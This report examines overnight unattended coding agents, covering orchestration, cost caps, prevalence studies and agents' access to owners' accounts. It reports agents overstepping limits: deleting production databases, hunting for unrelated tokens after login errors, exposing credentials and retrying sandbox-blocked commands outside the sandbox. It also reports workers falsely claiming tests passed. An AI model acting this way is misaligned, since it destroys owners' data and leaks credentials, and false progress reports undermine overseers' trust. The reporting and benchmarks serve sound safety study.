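The other gates control when Holloran is asked to review a pull request. Every CI check must pass first. If the main branch is broken, a label puts the open pull requests on hold, and one dedicated pull request repairs the branch for all of them. He used to allow a separate repair attempt in each pull request.

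The orchestrator assigns Holloran any issue or pull request that needs him. It writes decisions that are his to make to a file of numbered questions and isn't supposed to guess at them. A later run can then report that a task is "blocked on D-Q2". Each pull request carries a comment that lists the checks, the number of review rounds, and any findings the worker skipped, with reasons. Holloran reads the skipped findings first.

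One run in November opened 36 pull requests, most of which he merged within hours. The orchestrator also keeps notes on unusual failures for later runs to read. After five months it had 98 notes, some of which corrected errors in earlier ones.

Holloran's account is one developer's description of his own system, but he is open about its faults. Workers reported that tests passed when they had failed in CI. Logins failed without warning, some broken runs exited with the code for success, and Git sometimes hung on the machine, which had no screen. As many as fifteen agents ran on one computer, and they interfered with each other. He calls the prompts "the easy part" and advises anyone building something similar to start with this infrastructure and the gates.

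### Quotas, budgets and caps

A developer usually pays for a night's work through a subscription or an API key. A subscription has a fixed price, but the vendor limits usage. With an API key, the vendor charges for each token, so the bill rises for as long as the agent works. At the repomirror team's rate of $10.50 per agent-hour, one agent working for eight hours would cost $84.

Claude subscriptions have a usage allowance that refills every five hours and a weekly ceiling. Anthropic announced the weekly ceiling in July 2025, partly to curb subscribers who ran Claude Code in the background around the clock. Galea started running agents overnight because the five-hour allowance refills once or twice while he sleeps, and any unused portion doesn't carry over. But overnight usage still counts towards the weekly ceiling, and he warns that a few heavy nights can leave a developer short during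 the day.

Scripts have drawn on the same allowance as ordinary sessions. According to Galea, `claude -p` ran on his subscription login in June 2026 without an API key. Anthropic's cloud tasks also count against the subscription, and developers need a subscription account to create them. When the service launched in April, Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* listed daily limits of 5 runs on the Pro plan, 15 on Max, and 25 on Team and Enterprise. By November the company had hourly limits on each way of starting a run.

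Using up a subscription allowance mostly delays work. If the allowance runs out at 3 a.m., /goal pauses with the goal still set, and a session set to wait can continue by itself after the refill. Anthropic's cloud service rejects new runs until the allowance refills. A plain Bash loop doesn't pause, so it would keep restarting an agent that can't do anything.

Usage credits let work continue at metered prices once the subscription allowance is gone, so a developer who has turned them on may wake up to a bill instead of a paused run. If the credit runs out, Anthropic clears the goal, and the developer has to set it again after topping up the balance.

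Developers can set caps that stop a run outright, but these may cover less than they seem to. Galea runs each job with `--max-budget-usd 5`, which he describes as a hard ceiling. The cap applies to one command, so his three jobs could use $15 worth of tokens in a night, and a loop like Huntley's would get a new $5 at every restart. Limiting the number of iterations as well, as the Ralph plugin optionally does, would cap the loop's total spending.

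In Claude Code's /goal, a developer can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. Claude reports its progress against the clause, and the second model decides from the conversation whether the limit has been reached, so the limit is less reliable than a counter in the harness. Resuming the session also resets the turn count to zero.

When its token budget has nearly run out, Codex prompts the model to summarise its progress and the remaining work instead of starting anything new. Vaughan calls this a soft stop because a single turn that uses many tokens can overshoot the budget. In May he noted that there was no hard cap on the bill itself.

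Limits on starting runs, such as Anthropic's hourly limits and end dates in VS Code, don't affect a run that is already under way. A check like Holloran's reads the usage meters before the agent starts, so it also can't catch a run that becomes expensive an hour later.

Many projects set no visible limit on spending or turns. Lulla and colleagues had Claude Code annotate 256 repositories that showed signs of agent loops, and it recorded such a limit in 101 of them, about 39%. The real share may be higher, since a limit set in a vendor's account doesn't appear in the repository.

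### Documented overspending

A community repository that Lulla and colleagues reviewed describes a runaway "CI sweeper", a loop that looks for failing builds and tries to repair them, which used roughly eight million tokens in 48 hours. That is about 167,000 tokens an hour, close to the whole context that Huntley counted on for one agent. The cost depends on the model and on how many of the tokens were repeated input, which vendors usually charge less for.

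The figure is a secondhand anecdote, and better ones are scarce. Lulla and colleagues found that projects rarely publish what their loops consume, and that the logs they saw in the community repository contained template values instead of measurements. The same repository lists infinite fix loops, in which an agent keeps trying to repair the same failure, as a separate problem. A CI sweeper could easily get into one, because each failed repair leaves another broken build for it to find.

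The costs of cloud jobs can add up even when the loop works correctly. GitHub charges the tokens to whoever created the automation, at its standard rates. Cursor bills personal accounts the same way and always gives these agents the largest context window the model supports. A developer who forgets about an hourly job pays for 24 runs a day.

Holloran's overspending came mostly from CI minutes, the computing time in which GitHub builds and tests changes, and had little to do with tokens. After he made his repositories private, his agents used up a month's allowance of CI minutes in 11 days. He looks at a pull request only after it passes CI, so a run that opens 36 pull requests needs at least 36 rounds of tests, and more whenever a worker has to push a correction. A cap on Claude's tokens wouldn't have warned him, because the CI minutes came out of a separate allowance.

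## What developers hand over, and how common the practice is

Developers mostly leave agents six kinds of work overnight: porting code, refactoring it to a written standard, repairing failed builds, updating dependencies, clearing a backlog of issues, and running experiments against a metric. They differ mainly in how much of the desired result already exists when the agent starts.

### Ports, refactoring and repairs

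A port has the most complete target, because the original program already does what the new one should do. Most of the six repositories from the August 2025 hackathon were ports. A newer example is tsessebe, a TypeScript port of the Python data analysis library pandas. *Autoloop*, a page from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes how a scheduled agent is building almost all of it.

Autoloop, the prototype tool that runs this agent, needs a goal in plain English, a list of files the agent may change, and a command that outputs a number. On each scheduled run, the agent proposes a change and keeps it only if the number improves. One of tsessebe's loops adds pandas features one at a time. Another tries to speed up a sorting function. Its number is the port's running time divided by that of the pandas original, so a result below 1.0 means the port is faster. GitHub's researchers built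 tsessebe to show what their tool can do, so it is weak evidence of what developers elsewhere hand over.

For refactoring, developers give the agent a written standard instead of the original program, as Dex's team did in a six-hour run in August 2025. A standard leaves more to the agent's judgment, and in that run the agent itself decided when the code complied.

An agent repairing a failed build needs no written target, because the build either passes after the repair or it doesn't. Holloran's agents have been repairing builds since the summer of 2026. Lulla and colleagues found similar jobs in Orosz's July newsletter on loops, in which developers described stabilising flaky tests, which pass and fail unpredictably, and repairing end-to-end tests every night. These uses are plausible, but the evidence for them is anecdotal.

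Upgrading a dependency, an outside library that a program relies on, often means changing a version number and then fixing whatever stops working, which the project's tests may reveal. Developers usually give agents this work as part of a larger backlog. Of two developers who have described their overnight runs, one suggested asking an agent to look for outdated libraries and open an issue for each, and the other woke up to find that agents had merged several upgrades.

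### Seventy-one issues in nine hours

In the larger run, described in *Ralph Wiggum Loops*, h0bb3 left three agents working on a cyberpunk role-playing game for about nine hours, and together they closed 71 issues. Each agent ran in a Bash loop much like Huntley's, with instructions to complete one issue and exit.

An agent first chose the most urgent issue that didn't have an "in-development" label. It added the label so the other two agents would skip that issue, and created a separate working copy of the code. Then it wrote a failing test, wrote the code to make the test pass, opened a pull request, merged it and deployed the result.

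In 25 cases an agent still couldn't merge its work because another had changed the same code. h0bb3 puts the conflict rate at about 26%, which fits 25 failures in 96 attempts. An agent in this position had instructions to give up, close its pull request, delete its branch and remove the label. A later agent then started the issue again from the latest code. According to h0bb3, this resolved every conflict. Starting over wastes finished work, but no agent has to reconcile competing changes while its owner is asleep.

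Claude Code also crashed twice during the run, and an agent's shell got stuck three times. An agent would sometimes delete its working folder while its shell was still inside it. h0bb3 added explicit instructions to leave the folder first, which prevented about 90% of the crashes. Occasionally two agents found the same bug and both opened an issue for it.

The total of 71 includes work that the agents found themselves. One agent picked up an issue asking for an audit of the game's interface and opened six more issues, which later agents worked on. The game advanced by 37 minor versions overnight, and h0bb3 counts each as a completed feature or fix, so the number of closed issues isn't the number of finished features. The post ends with a joke about having 71 new features to review, which the agents had already merged and deployed.

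### Eleven pull requests and a stuck agent

In *Eleven PRs while I slept*, Hellström, a developer in Stockholm, describes a smaller result from a more elaborate system. Hellström had built an orchestrator that assigned issues to Claude Code agents, restarted any that stalled, and merged pull requests that passed the tests. It first ran unsupervised on the night of 1 March, almost certainly in 2026. Hellström doesn't give the year, but Claude Code was only days old on that date in 2025.

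In seven and a half hours the system merged 11 pull requests and set aside 9 for Hellström to review. The merged changes included bug fixes, new features, extra tests and dependency upgrades.

The system handed out 103 tasks that night, but they covered only 54 different issues. Hellström blames a timing fault that let two checks of the backlog assign the same issue. Eight agents stalled and had to start again, which would explain only a small part of the 49 repeats. Another agent was stuck for more than six hours because the system had no time limit. When the backlog ran out, the scheduler kept checking it at the same rate, and 94.5% of its 686 cycles found no work. Restarting the orchestrator killed every running agent and lost any unfinished work.

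Hellström was more worried about what the system had merged. It accepted any change that passed the tests, however large or complicated, and didn't run the tests again afterwards. Hellström attributed the good outcome to luck and wanted more safeguards before the next run.

A list of planned features can serve as a backlog too. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, describes a November night in which agents built 11 features for an iPhone note-taking app, one after another. A managing session approved each agent's plan, and two models from different companies reviewed each change. The reviewers found 127 problems, about 36 of them real bugs. One feature, a bundle of eight small jobs, took 241 minutes, more than a quarter of the night. The round of fixes after its review took longer than each of three other features did from start to finish.

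### Autoresearch and its 700 experiments

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a project in which an agent looks for better ways to train a small language model. The agent works to improve a score, rather than to copy existing software or close issues.

A person writes program.md, which tells the agent in plain English what to explore. The agent edits train.py, which contains the model and its training procedure. A third file, prepare.py, handles the data. The agent can't edit prepare.py, install packages or change how the project calculates the score, so it can't improve its result by making the test easier (techntrek, 2026).

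Data Science Dojo breaks the loop into five steps:

1. The agent reads program.md and all of train.py, which is about 630 lines long.
2. It decides what to try and edits train.py.
3. It trains the model for five minutes and sends the output to a log file.
4. It reads the score and the peak memory use from the log.
5. If the score has improved, it commits the change to Git. If not, it reverts the change.

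The agent then repeats the process with another idea. It works on a separate Git branch. According to Garry's List, successful changes accumulate there, so each experiment builds on the best version so far.

The score, validation bits per byte, measures how well the model predicts text it didn't see in training, and lower is better. Because the unit is a byte of text rather than a token, the agent can change the model's vocabulary without distorting the comparison. The five-minute limit also helps keep versions comparable. A larger model might do better with more training time, but it has to beat the current version in the same five minutes.

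The limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 a night. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let the agent run for two days, and that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. (At 12 an hour, 700 experiments would take 58 hours, so either the two days are approximate or some experiments ended early.) Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. This was a valuable check because changes that helped the small model might not have helped a larger one.

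A success rate of one in 35 matters little here because a failed experiment takes five minutes and the agent discards it without anyone having to read it. The same rate would be poor for an agent closing issues. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, also ran autoresearch overnight, on a model that used internal company data.

### What suits a loop, and what developers keep

A program can check the result of each of these jobs, at least in part, and a failed attempt is easy to discard. Ronacher's exception for ports fits this pattern. Lulla and colleagues cite similar advice from Osmani, who recommends choosing a level of autonomy for each task and raising it only as far as the team can verify the result with acceptable effort.

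The jobs are also small, or the developer has split them into smaller ones. h0bb3 considers "Add user authentication" too vague for an issue and would specify the method and the existing code to follow. Blahunka's bundle of eight items shows what can happen when a job is too big.

Developers usually decide what to build themselves. h0bb3 keeps exploratory work, architectural decisions and other judgment calls out of the loop. The game's design document ran to more than 50 pages before the agents started, though Claude helped by interviewing h0bb3 about the design and writing a draft from the answers. In autoresearch, the person is responsible for program.md.

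Thoughtful Technologist's *Automating Myself Out of Development* is a developer's account of giving up these decisions gradually and with some reluctance. Every 15 minutes, a script on a rented server looks for the oldest issue labeled "ready" and starts Claude Code on it. At first the developer worked out each feature with Claude during the day, approved the specification and plan, and left only the coding for the night. In the morning the developer read the changes and labeled the good ones "merge".

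The developer later let Claude also draft specifications, but only for issues labeled to allow it. With each draft, Claude must include a log giving a source and a confidence level for every answer it assumed on the developer's behalf, so the developer can quickly find the guesses. Claude then waits for the developer to approve or edit the specification, and waits again after drafting a plan.

The developer still believes that people "must not delegate thinking to AI", and expects to find the limit of delegation by going past it. The system has helped clear small backlog items, but the developer doesn't feel more productive, partly because of the delay between having an idea and seeing it work. The developer is now short of time for planning and review rather than for coding.

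Attended sessions have a similar division of labour. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A model classified the decisions from the transcripts. In an attended session, the developer can settle a planning question when it comes up. Overnight, the agent has to settle any question the developer didn't anticipate, unless it can put the question aside until morning, as Holloran's does.

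Some developers also let agents decide some of what to work on next. h0bb3's agents opened issues that other agents then completed, and Holloran's agents turn ideas from earlier pull requests into new issues.

### Counting loops in public repositories

These accounts don't show how many other developers do the same. Lulla and colleagues made the most careful count so far, using public code on GitHub. They began with 36,710 actively maintained repositories in ten programming languages. A language model had classified each repository as an engineered software project. Removing duplicates and repositories that were no longer available left 36,487.

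On 19 August 2026, they searched these for files that start any of eight coding agents on a schedule or in response to an event, excluding workflows that run only when a person asks for them. They also examined commit histories for signs that an agent was regularly updating its own notes. The two searches produced 256 candidates.

Claude Code then judged whether each candidate ran an autonomous loop, using one model to answer and another to try to refute that answer. One researcher checked the labels against archived records of the runs and kept 196 of them. The researchers confirmed loops in 217 repositories, or 0.59% of the sample. Claude Code was the main agent in 189 of those repositories.

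Of the loops, 21 ran mainly on a schedule and 15 mixed schedules with repository events. Together, these amount to about one repository in a thousand. Events triggered another 180, and one had run until its workflow broke. The 0.59% figure overstates how common overnight coding is, since most of the event-driven loops didn't write features.

For loops in general, however, the figure is probably too low, because the search covered only what developers had put on GitHub. Cron jobs and /loop timers stay on the developer's own machine. Of the 323 trigger files the search matched, 322 were GitHub Actions workflows and one was a committed shell script.

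Code from a private loop may well reach GitHub, but it looks like any other code. Agents and teams label their commits inconsistently, and an agent's 3 a.m. commit may carry the developer's name. Even a clear label wouldn't show whether the developer was watching. A search of GitHub would miss Holloran's system, because its schedule is on his Mac mini and his repositories are private.

Signs of agents in general are much easier to find. Lulla and colleagues counted 3,507 repositories, nearly 10% of the sample, with at least two branches named in a style that coding agents use. They couldn't tell how much of this work was unattended. They also didn't inspect a sample of the repositories where their search found nothing, so they can't estimate how many loops it missed. The study's sample also left out many of the small personal projects where Osmani recalls developers trying most of the early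 loops.

Orosz asked practitioners about this and received about 210 replies. Most of the concrete examples were scheduled jobs or event triggers. Developers who use loops were probably more likely to answer, so the replies are better evidence of what people do with loops than of how many people use them.

### How long agents work at a stretch

The companies that make coding agents can also see private use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, measured from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

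The 99.9th percentile of turn duration, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed to it. The duration then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users may have changed the mix, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned to narrower work tasks after spending the holidays on hobby projects.

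These figures cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude Galea's overnight script, the runs on Holloran's Mac mini and anything else run in headless mode. Anthropic again left out non-interactive use in its June study of decisions. It called such use "a substantial share of activity" and made measuring it a priority, but didn't publish the share.

Including those runs in the turn figures wouldn't solve the problem, because an outer loop splits a long run into short sessions. h0bb3's three agents made roughly 96 attempts at an issue in about 27 agent-hours, an average of about 17 minutes per attempt. Measured by attempt length, the nine-hour run would look like a series of fairly ordinary sessions.

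A long turn, however, may contain little work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyses Claude Code use at companies that are customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. In its data, which runs to late April 2026, the 99.9th percentile for turn length was 94 minutes, about twice Anthropic's January figure. But Jellyfish counts idle time as part of a turn. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for CI to finish, and another woke every ten minutes to check something and produced no output.

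Blahunka measured this waiting by having an agent account for every second of the November night. The run lasted 14.6 hours, but the model was thinking or writing for only 227 minutes, or 26% of the time. The agent spent two thirds of the night testing the app in a simulated iPhone and recording video to prove that each feature worked.

OpenAI has published newer figures, though none measures how long an agent runs unattended. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used Codex data from the first half of 2026 and found that more than 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. That would be at least half a million people, since OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than five million weekly users in early June. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and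 spreadsheets* reports that about half of users now have more than one task running at once, up from less than a third in mid-April. Many of them may be at their desks, as Osmani is with his parallel agents.

Users are also giving Codex larger tasks. In May, according to OpenAI, more than 70% of them asked for something that would take a person over an hour. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. Both figures estimate how long a person would need, and Codex might finish an eight-hour task much sooner, while the developer is still at the keyboard.

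### Why a 27-hour time horizon isn't a 27-hour run

The evaluation organisation METR also measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months.

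In February, Anthropic compared the length of Claude Code turns with an earlier METR result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code turns was about 42 minutes. Anthropic took this as a sign that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, but it acknowledged that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The horizon is an estimate of how long a person would need to do the work, while turn length is elapsed time. A fast model could have a long horizon and short turns even if its users never interrupted it.

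The conditions also differ. No person steps in during METR's tests, and a mistake has no consequences outside them, whereas in ordinary use Claude stops to ask questions and people interrupt it. The horizon is based on a 50% success rate, which is poor odds for a developer who has one night and one large task. That rate suits autoresearch much better, because the agent can fail repeatedly overnight and still produce something by morning.

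The number of hours is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individuals differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

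Models also do worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. This supports how developers like h0bb3 divide the work.

Companies' records of real tasks give shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform for the company's own researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR horizons extrapolated from other benchmark scores. At an 80% success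 rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

These ratios come from AI researchers at two large companies and may not apply to a developer updating libraries on a side project. But the developer's repository is probably more like the researchers' repositories than like METR's test tasks, because the developer's instructions may be incomplete and the repository's own tests may miss mistakes. A 27-hour horizon is therefore a poor guide to how large a task to leave an agent overnight.

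## What the agent can reach on its owner's machine and accounts

When a developer starts a coding agent from the terminal, the operating system runs it under the developer's own user account. The system applies the account's permissions whether a person or a model chose the command, so the agent's commands have the same rights as the developer's. Permission prompts come from the agent's harness, and a developer who switches them off for the night removes most of the safeguards against the agent doing anything the account allows.

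### What the account includes

The agent starts in the project folder, but its shell commands can reach any other folder that the developer can open. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders. A command that follows a junction can delete files far from the folder the developer intended.

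Saved keys and tokens let the agent reach beyond the machine. A token works like a password that any program holding it can use. Developers keep tokens in environment variables, in the settings folders of command-line tools, and in project files usually named .env. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and, without being asked, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens so it could finish.

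An agent with a saved GitHub login can push code, delete branches and merge pull requests if the developer can. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one entry an agent deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, and in another it uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster.

An agent with access to a cloud account can also spend money. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up Microsoft's Azure cloud service for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the price. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

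The .env file of a small web application often holds the address and password of its production database, which is the live one customers use. In July 2026 SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, and that only part of the data could be recovered from backups.

The agent also needs network access to reach its model, and unless something restricts that access, it can send anything it can read to other addresses. Even when the agent makes no mistake, the files it reads go to the company that runs the model.

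Connectors further extend the agent's reach to tools such as a browser, an issue tracker or a database. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link agents to tools. A connector that runs locally is a separate program with the developer's full access, and it may have its own login.

### Three deleted databases

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's agent with Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup's Saturday Morning Operations* (2026), the agent encountered a credential mismatch, looked for a way to fix it, and found a token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the hosting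 provider, Railway, accepted it for any operation.

The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held both the live database and its recent backups. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the owners hadn't realised the token allowed this, and that they eventually recovered the data. It also warns that some details come from the agent's own explanation, which may be unreliable. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* places the deletion in the afternoon. It isn't clear whether Crane was watching, but he would have had little time to react.

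Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online learning community DataTalks.Club, was at his laptop when he lost a database in early 2026. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* is an interview with him about the accident. To save money, he wanted to run a second site on the same Amazon cloud infrastructure as the first. Claude advised against it, according to Tom's Hardware, but he went ahead.

Grigorev manages the infrastructure with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. One command lists the changes Terraform would make and another carries them out, so a person can review the list in between. Grigorev says he let Claude Code run both commands instead of reviewing the list himself, in a passage that commenters discuss in the forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026).

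Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify which resources were real. It deleted the live system instead of only removing duplicates. Grigorev lost two and a half years of course records and the snapshots he had relied on as backups. He noticed only after the deletion had begun. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day.

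In the earliest of the three cases, in July 2025, an agent from the online programming service Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent had been told repeatedly not to make changes. Those instructions show that the user had been directing the agent, but not whether anyone was watching when it ran the command. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records.

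There is no evidence that any of these incidents happened during an overnight run. Grigorev was present but didn't prevent the damage to his database, because he had skipped the one step where he could have caught the mistake. At PocketOS, the token's excessive rights would have been equally dangerous at any time of day. A sleeping owner mainly loses the chance to stop a slower accident partway through and start the recovery immediately.

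### How often agents overstep

Public incident reports can't show how often such accidents happen, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing goes wrong. Kumar and colleagues' registry has 487 records, including 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. Among the records in which a generative AI system acted, real harm occurred in 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems and 8% of those in which a person approved the actions.

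Kumar and colleagues warn against treating that as a strong argument against unattended runs. Their records of approval-based systems are almost all weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, usually without hurting anyone, while the records of autonomous systems include many more failures and attacks from real use.

Al Hasan and Biswas looked at 16,586 GitHub issues users filed about coding models and tools, and confirmed 547 safety failures. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations, 100 bypassed an access control and 44 leaked secrets, with some incidents in more than one group. In total, 170 of the 547 failures led to data loss. More than 65% of the incidents arose during bug fixing and setup or configuration, and developers often leave bug fixing to an agent overnight.

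Experiments can measure how often agents take unauthorised actions, but only on artificial tasks. Qu and colleagues ran four coding agents about 7,500 times on 500 harmless requests. They call an action overeager if the user didn't authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a sensitive location such as the folder of login keys. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder. Two of the files are rubbish, but another, .env.old, is the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted it.

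Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. The fourth agent, OpenHands, stops to ask whether it should continue. It overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, but it is of limited use to a developer who is asleep and can't answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on which agent it ran in, so the choice of agent mattered a great deal.

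*SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark, found unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks. In one task, a routine database migration, all four agents tested exposed production credentials. The scenarios are designed to draw out this behaviour, so the percentage isn't an estimate of how often overnight runs go wrong. Both benchmarks show that an agent can finish the job correctly and still do damage that a test of the finished work would miss.

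### Four places to run the agent

A developer can limit the damage by changing where the agent runs and which accounts it uses.

| Arrangement | What a mistake could destroy | What it could disclose | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own account | Anything the owner can delete, including live databases and cloud resources | Every file and saved token the owner can read | Nothing, since all tools and logins already work |
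| A separate user or bot account | Files and repositories that account can write to | Its own tokens, and whatever the owner has shared with it | Sharing files, tools and logins between accounts |
| A container or virtual machine | The folders the owner makes available inside it, and anything its tokens can delete | Those folders and tokens, if the network lets them out | Work that needs other containers, local databases, special hardware or new web addresses |
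| A vendor's cloud | What it can write to in the connected repositories and services | Repository contents, and any secrets the owner adds | Work that needs uncommitted changes, local tools or the home network |

Claude Code's built-in sandbox partly limits agents that stay on the owner's account. It is off by default. When a developer turns it on, the operating system restricts where shell commands can write and which websites they can reach. The sandbox does not cover Claude's file tools, local connectors, or hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in a session).

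The shell sandbox also has two gaps that matter in overnight runs. If the computer lacks a package that the sandbox needs, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. And if the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, which needs no approval in bypass mode. Developers can close both gaps in the settings, but Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the shell sandbox on its own is still not enough for fully unattended runs.

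A separate user account on the same computer protects the owner's files if their permissions keep other users out. A GitHub bot account, such as the one Holloran's workers use, limits what the agent can do in repositories. Neither replaces the other. An agent that pushes code as a bot but runs under the owner's login can still read the owner's keys, one of which may give access to the owner's GitHub account.

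In a container or virtual machine, by contrast, the agent can't see files on the host computer unless the developer mounts them, or makes them available inside, according to workmux, a tool for running agents in isolation. A virtual machine provides stronger separation because it has its own operating system core, while a container shares the host's. Anthropic tells developers who turn on bypass mode always to use a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, which puts the whole agent inside the sandbox, including its file tools and connectors.

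A container protects only the files and credentials that are kept out of it. *How to Run Claude Code Safely*, by Helix, a company that sells software for running agents, says that people mount their .env file and sometimes their whole home folder in the container. It also says that the firewall provides most of the security and that most setups skip it. Without a firewall, a container can stop an agent from deleting the owner's photos but not from sending a mounted password anywhere on the internet. Anthropic's example container includes a firewall that blocks every address the developer hasn't approved.

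In Anthropic's cloud, each session runs in its own virtual machine and never holds the owner's real GitHub token. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the agent instead gets a restricted credential, which it presents to an intermediary program. The program checks the request, including whether the agent is pushing to the permitted branch, before adding the real token and forwarding the request to GitHub. This would stop an agent from deleting other branches by mistake, but it doesn't protect a production database if the owner has given the session its password.

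### Why the limits loosen

Each limit is likely to block something that a legitimate task needs. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because every new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. For example, Anthropic's documentation shows how to run some commands for Docker, the most common program for running containers, outside the shell sandbox, but they then have the developer's full access. Blahunka's agents couldn't have run their simulated iPhone in an ordinary Linux container, because Apple's simulator runs only on a Mac.

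Debugging may also tempt a developer to hand over the production password. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) follows one team and its agent through eight production database incidents and concludes that lack of access held the agent back more than weak reasoning did. A read-only login would let the agent investigate many such problems without being able to delete anything, though the agent could still disclose customers' data.

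A developer who is watching a run can grant access when the agent first needs it. Before an overnight run, the developer has to guess what access the agent will need, and if they grant too little, it may get nothing useful done. Granting broad access is easier, and that access tends to stay in place afterwards.

A loose limit can also have effects after the run ends. Anthropic warns that a session in the sandbox runtime that can write to Claude Code's configuration paths can add hooks, connectors or permission rules that take effect outside the sandbox the next time the developer starts the agent. It advises developers to review those paths after each unattended run.

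### What published setups declare

Two studies of public repositories show some of the limits that developers write down. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 repositories containing assembled agent setups and found at least one of three kinds of exposure in 409 of them (15.4%).

The most common problem was an unpinned connector, one whose configuration doesn't specify a version. It appeared in 260 setups, or 24.5% of those that used MCP connectors. Each installation or update of an unpinned connector may fetch different code, so a faulty or malicious new release could run on the developer's machine without anyone choosing it.

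The other two kinds involve approval in advance. In 67 setups, the settings approved all shell commands or a program that can run almost anything, such as Python. In 101, a skill (a reusable package of instructions for the agent) gave broad advance approval to the tools it uses. Broad approval isn't necessarily a mistake, since the setup may run in a well-isolated container. Kapner and colleagues measured the permissions declared in the files, not what happened when anyone used them. They also found the repositories partly through lists and topics devoted to agent tools, so 15.4% isn't an estimate for developers in general.

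Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, searched 6,145 agent configuration files for permission boundaries and found any in fewer than 1%, compared with 33% of the GitHub Actions workflows in the study. Madatha calls the result indicative only, because the search program was fragile and the figure rests on 31 confirmed cases. Some of the file formats also have no syntax for permissions, and the count leaves out limits that developers set in a container or in personal settings.

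The same study found text resembling a password or key in 3.18% of the files, though some matches may not be working credentials. It also found that 10.1% of the files were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, so a careless setting can spread to developers who never chose it.

### Written rules and enforced limits

Many developers write limits as instructions to the model in files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests whatever the model decides, using a fixed list and no AI.

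Dhuri built small programming projects with four temptations in them:

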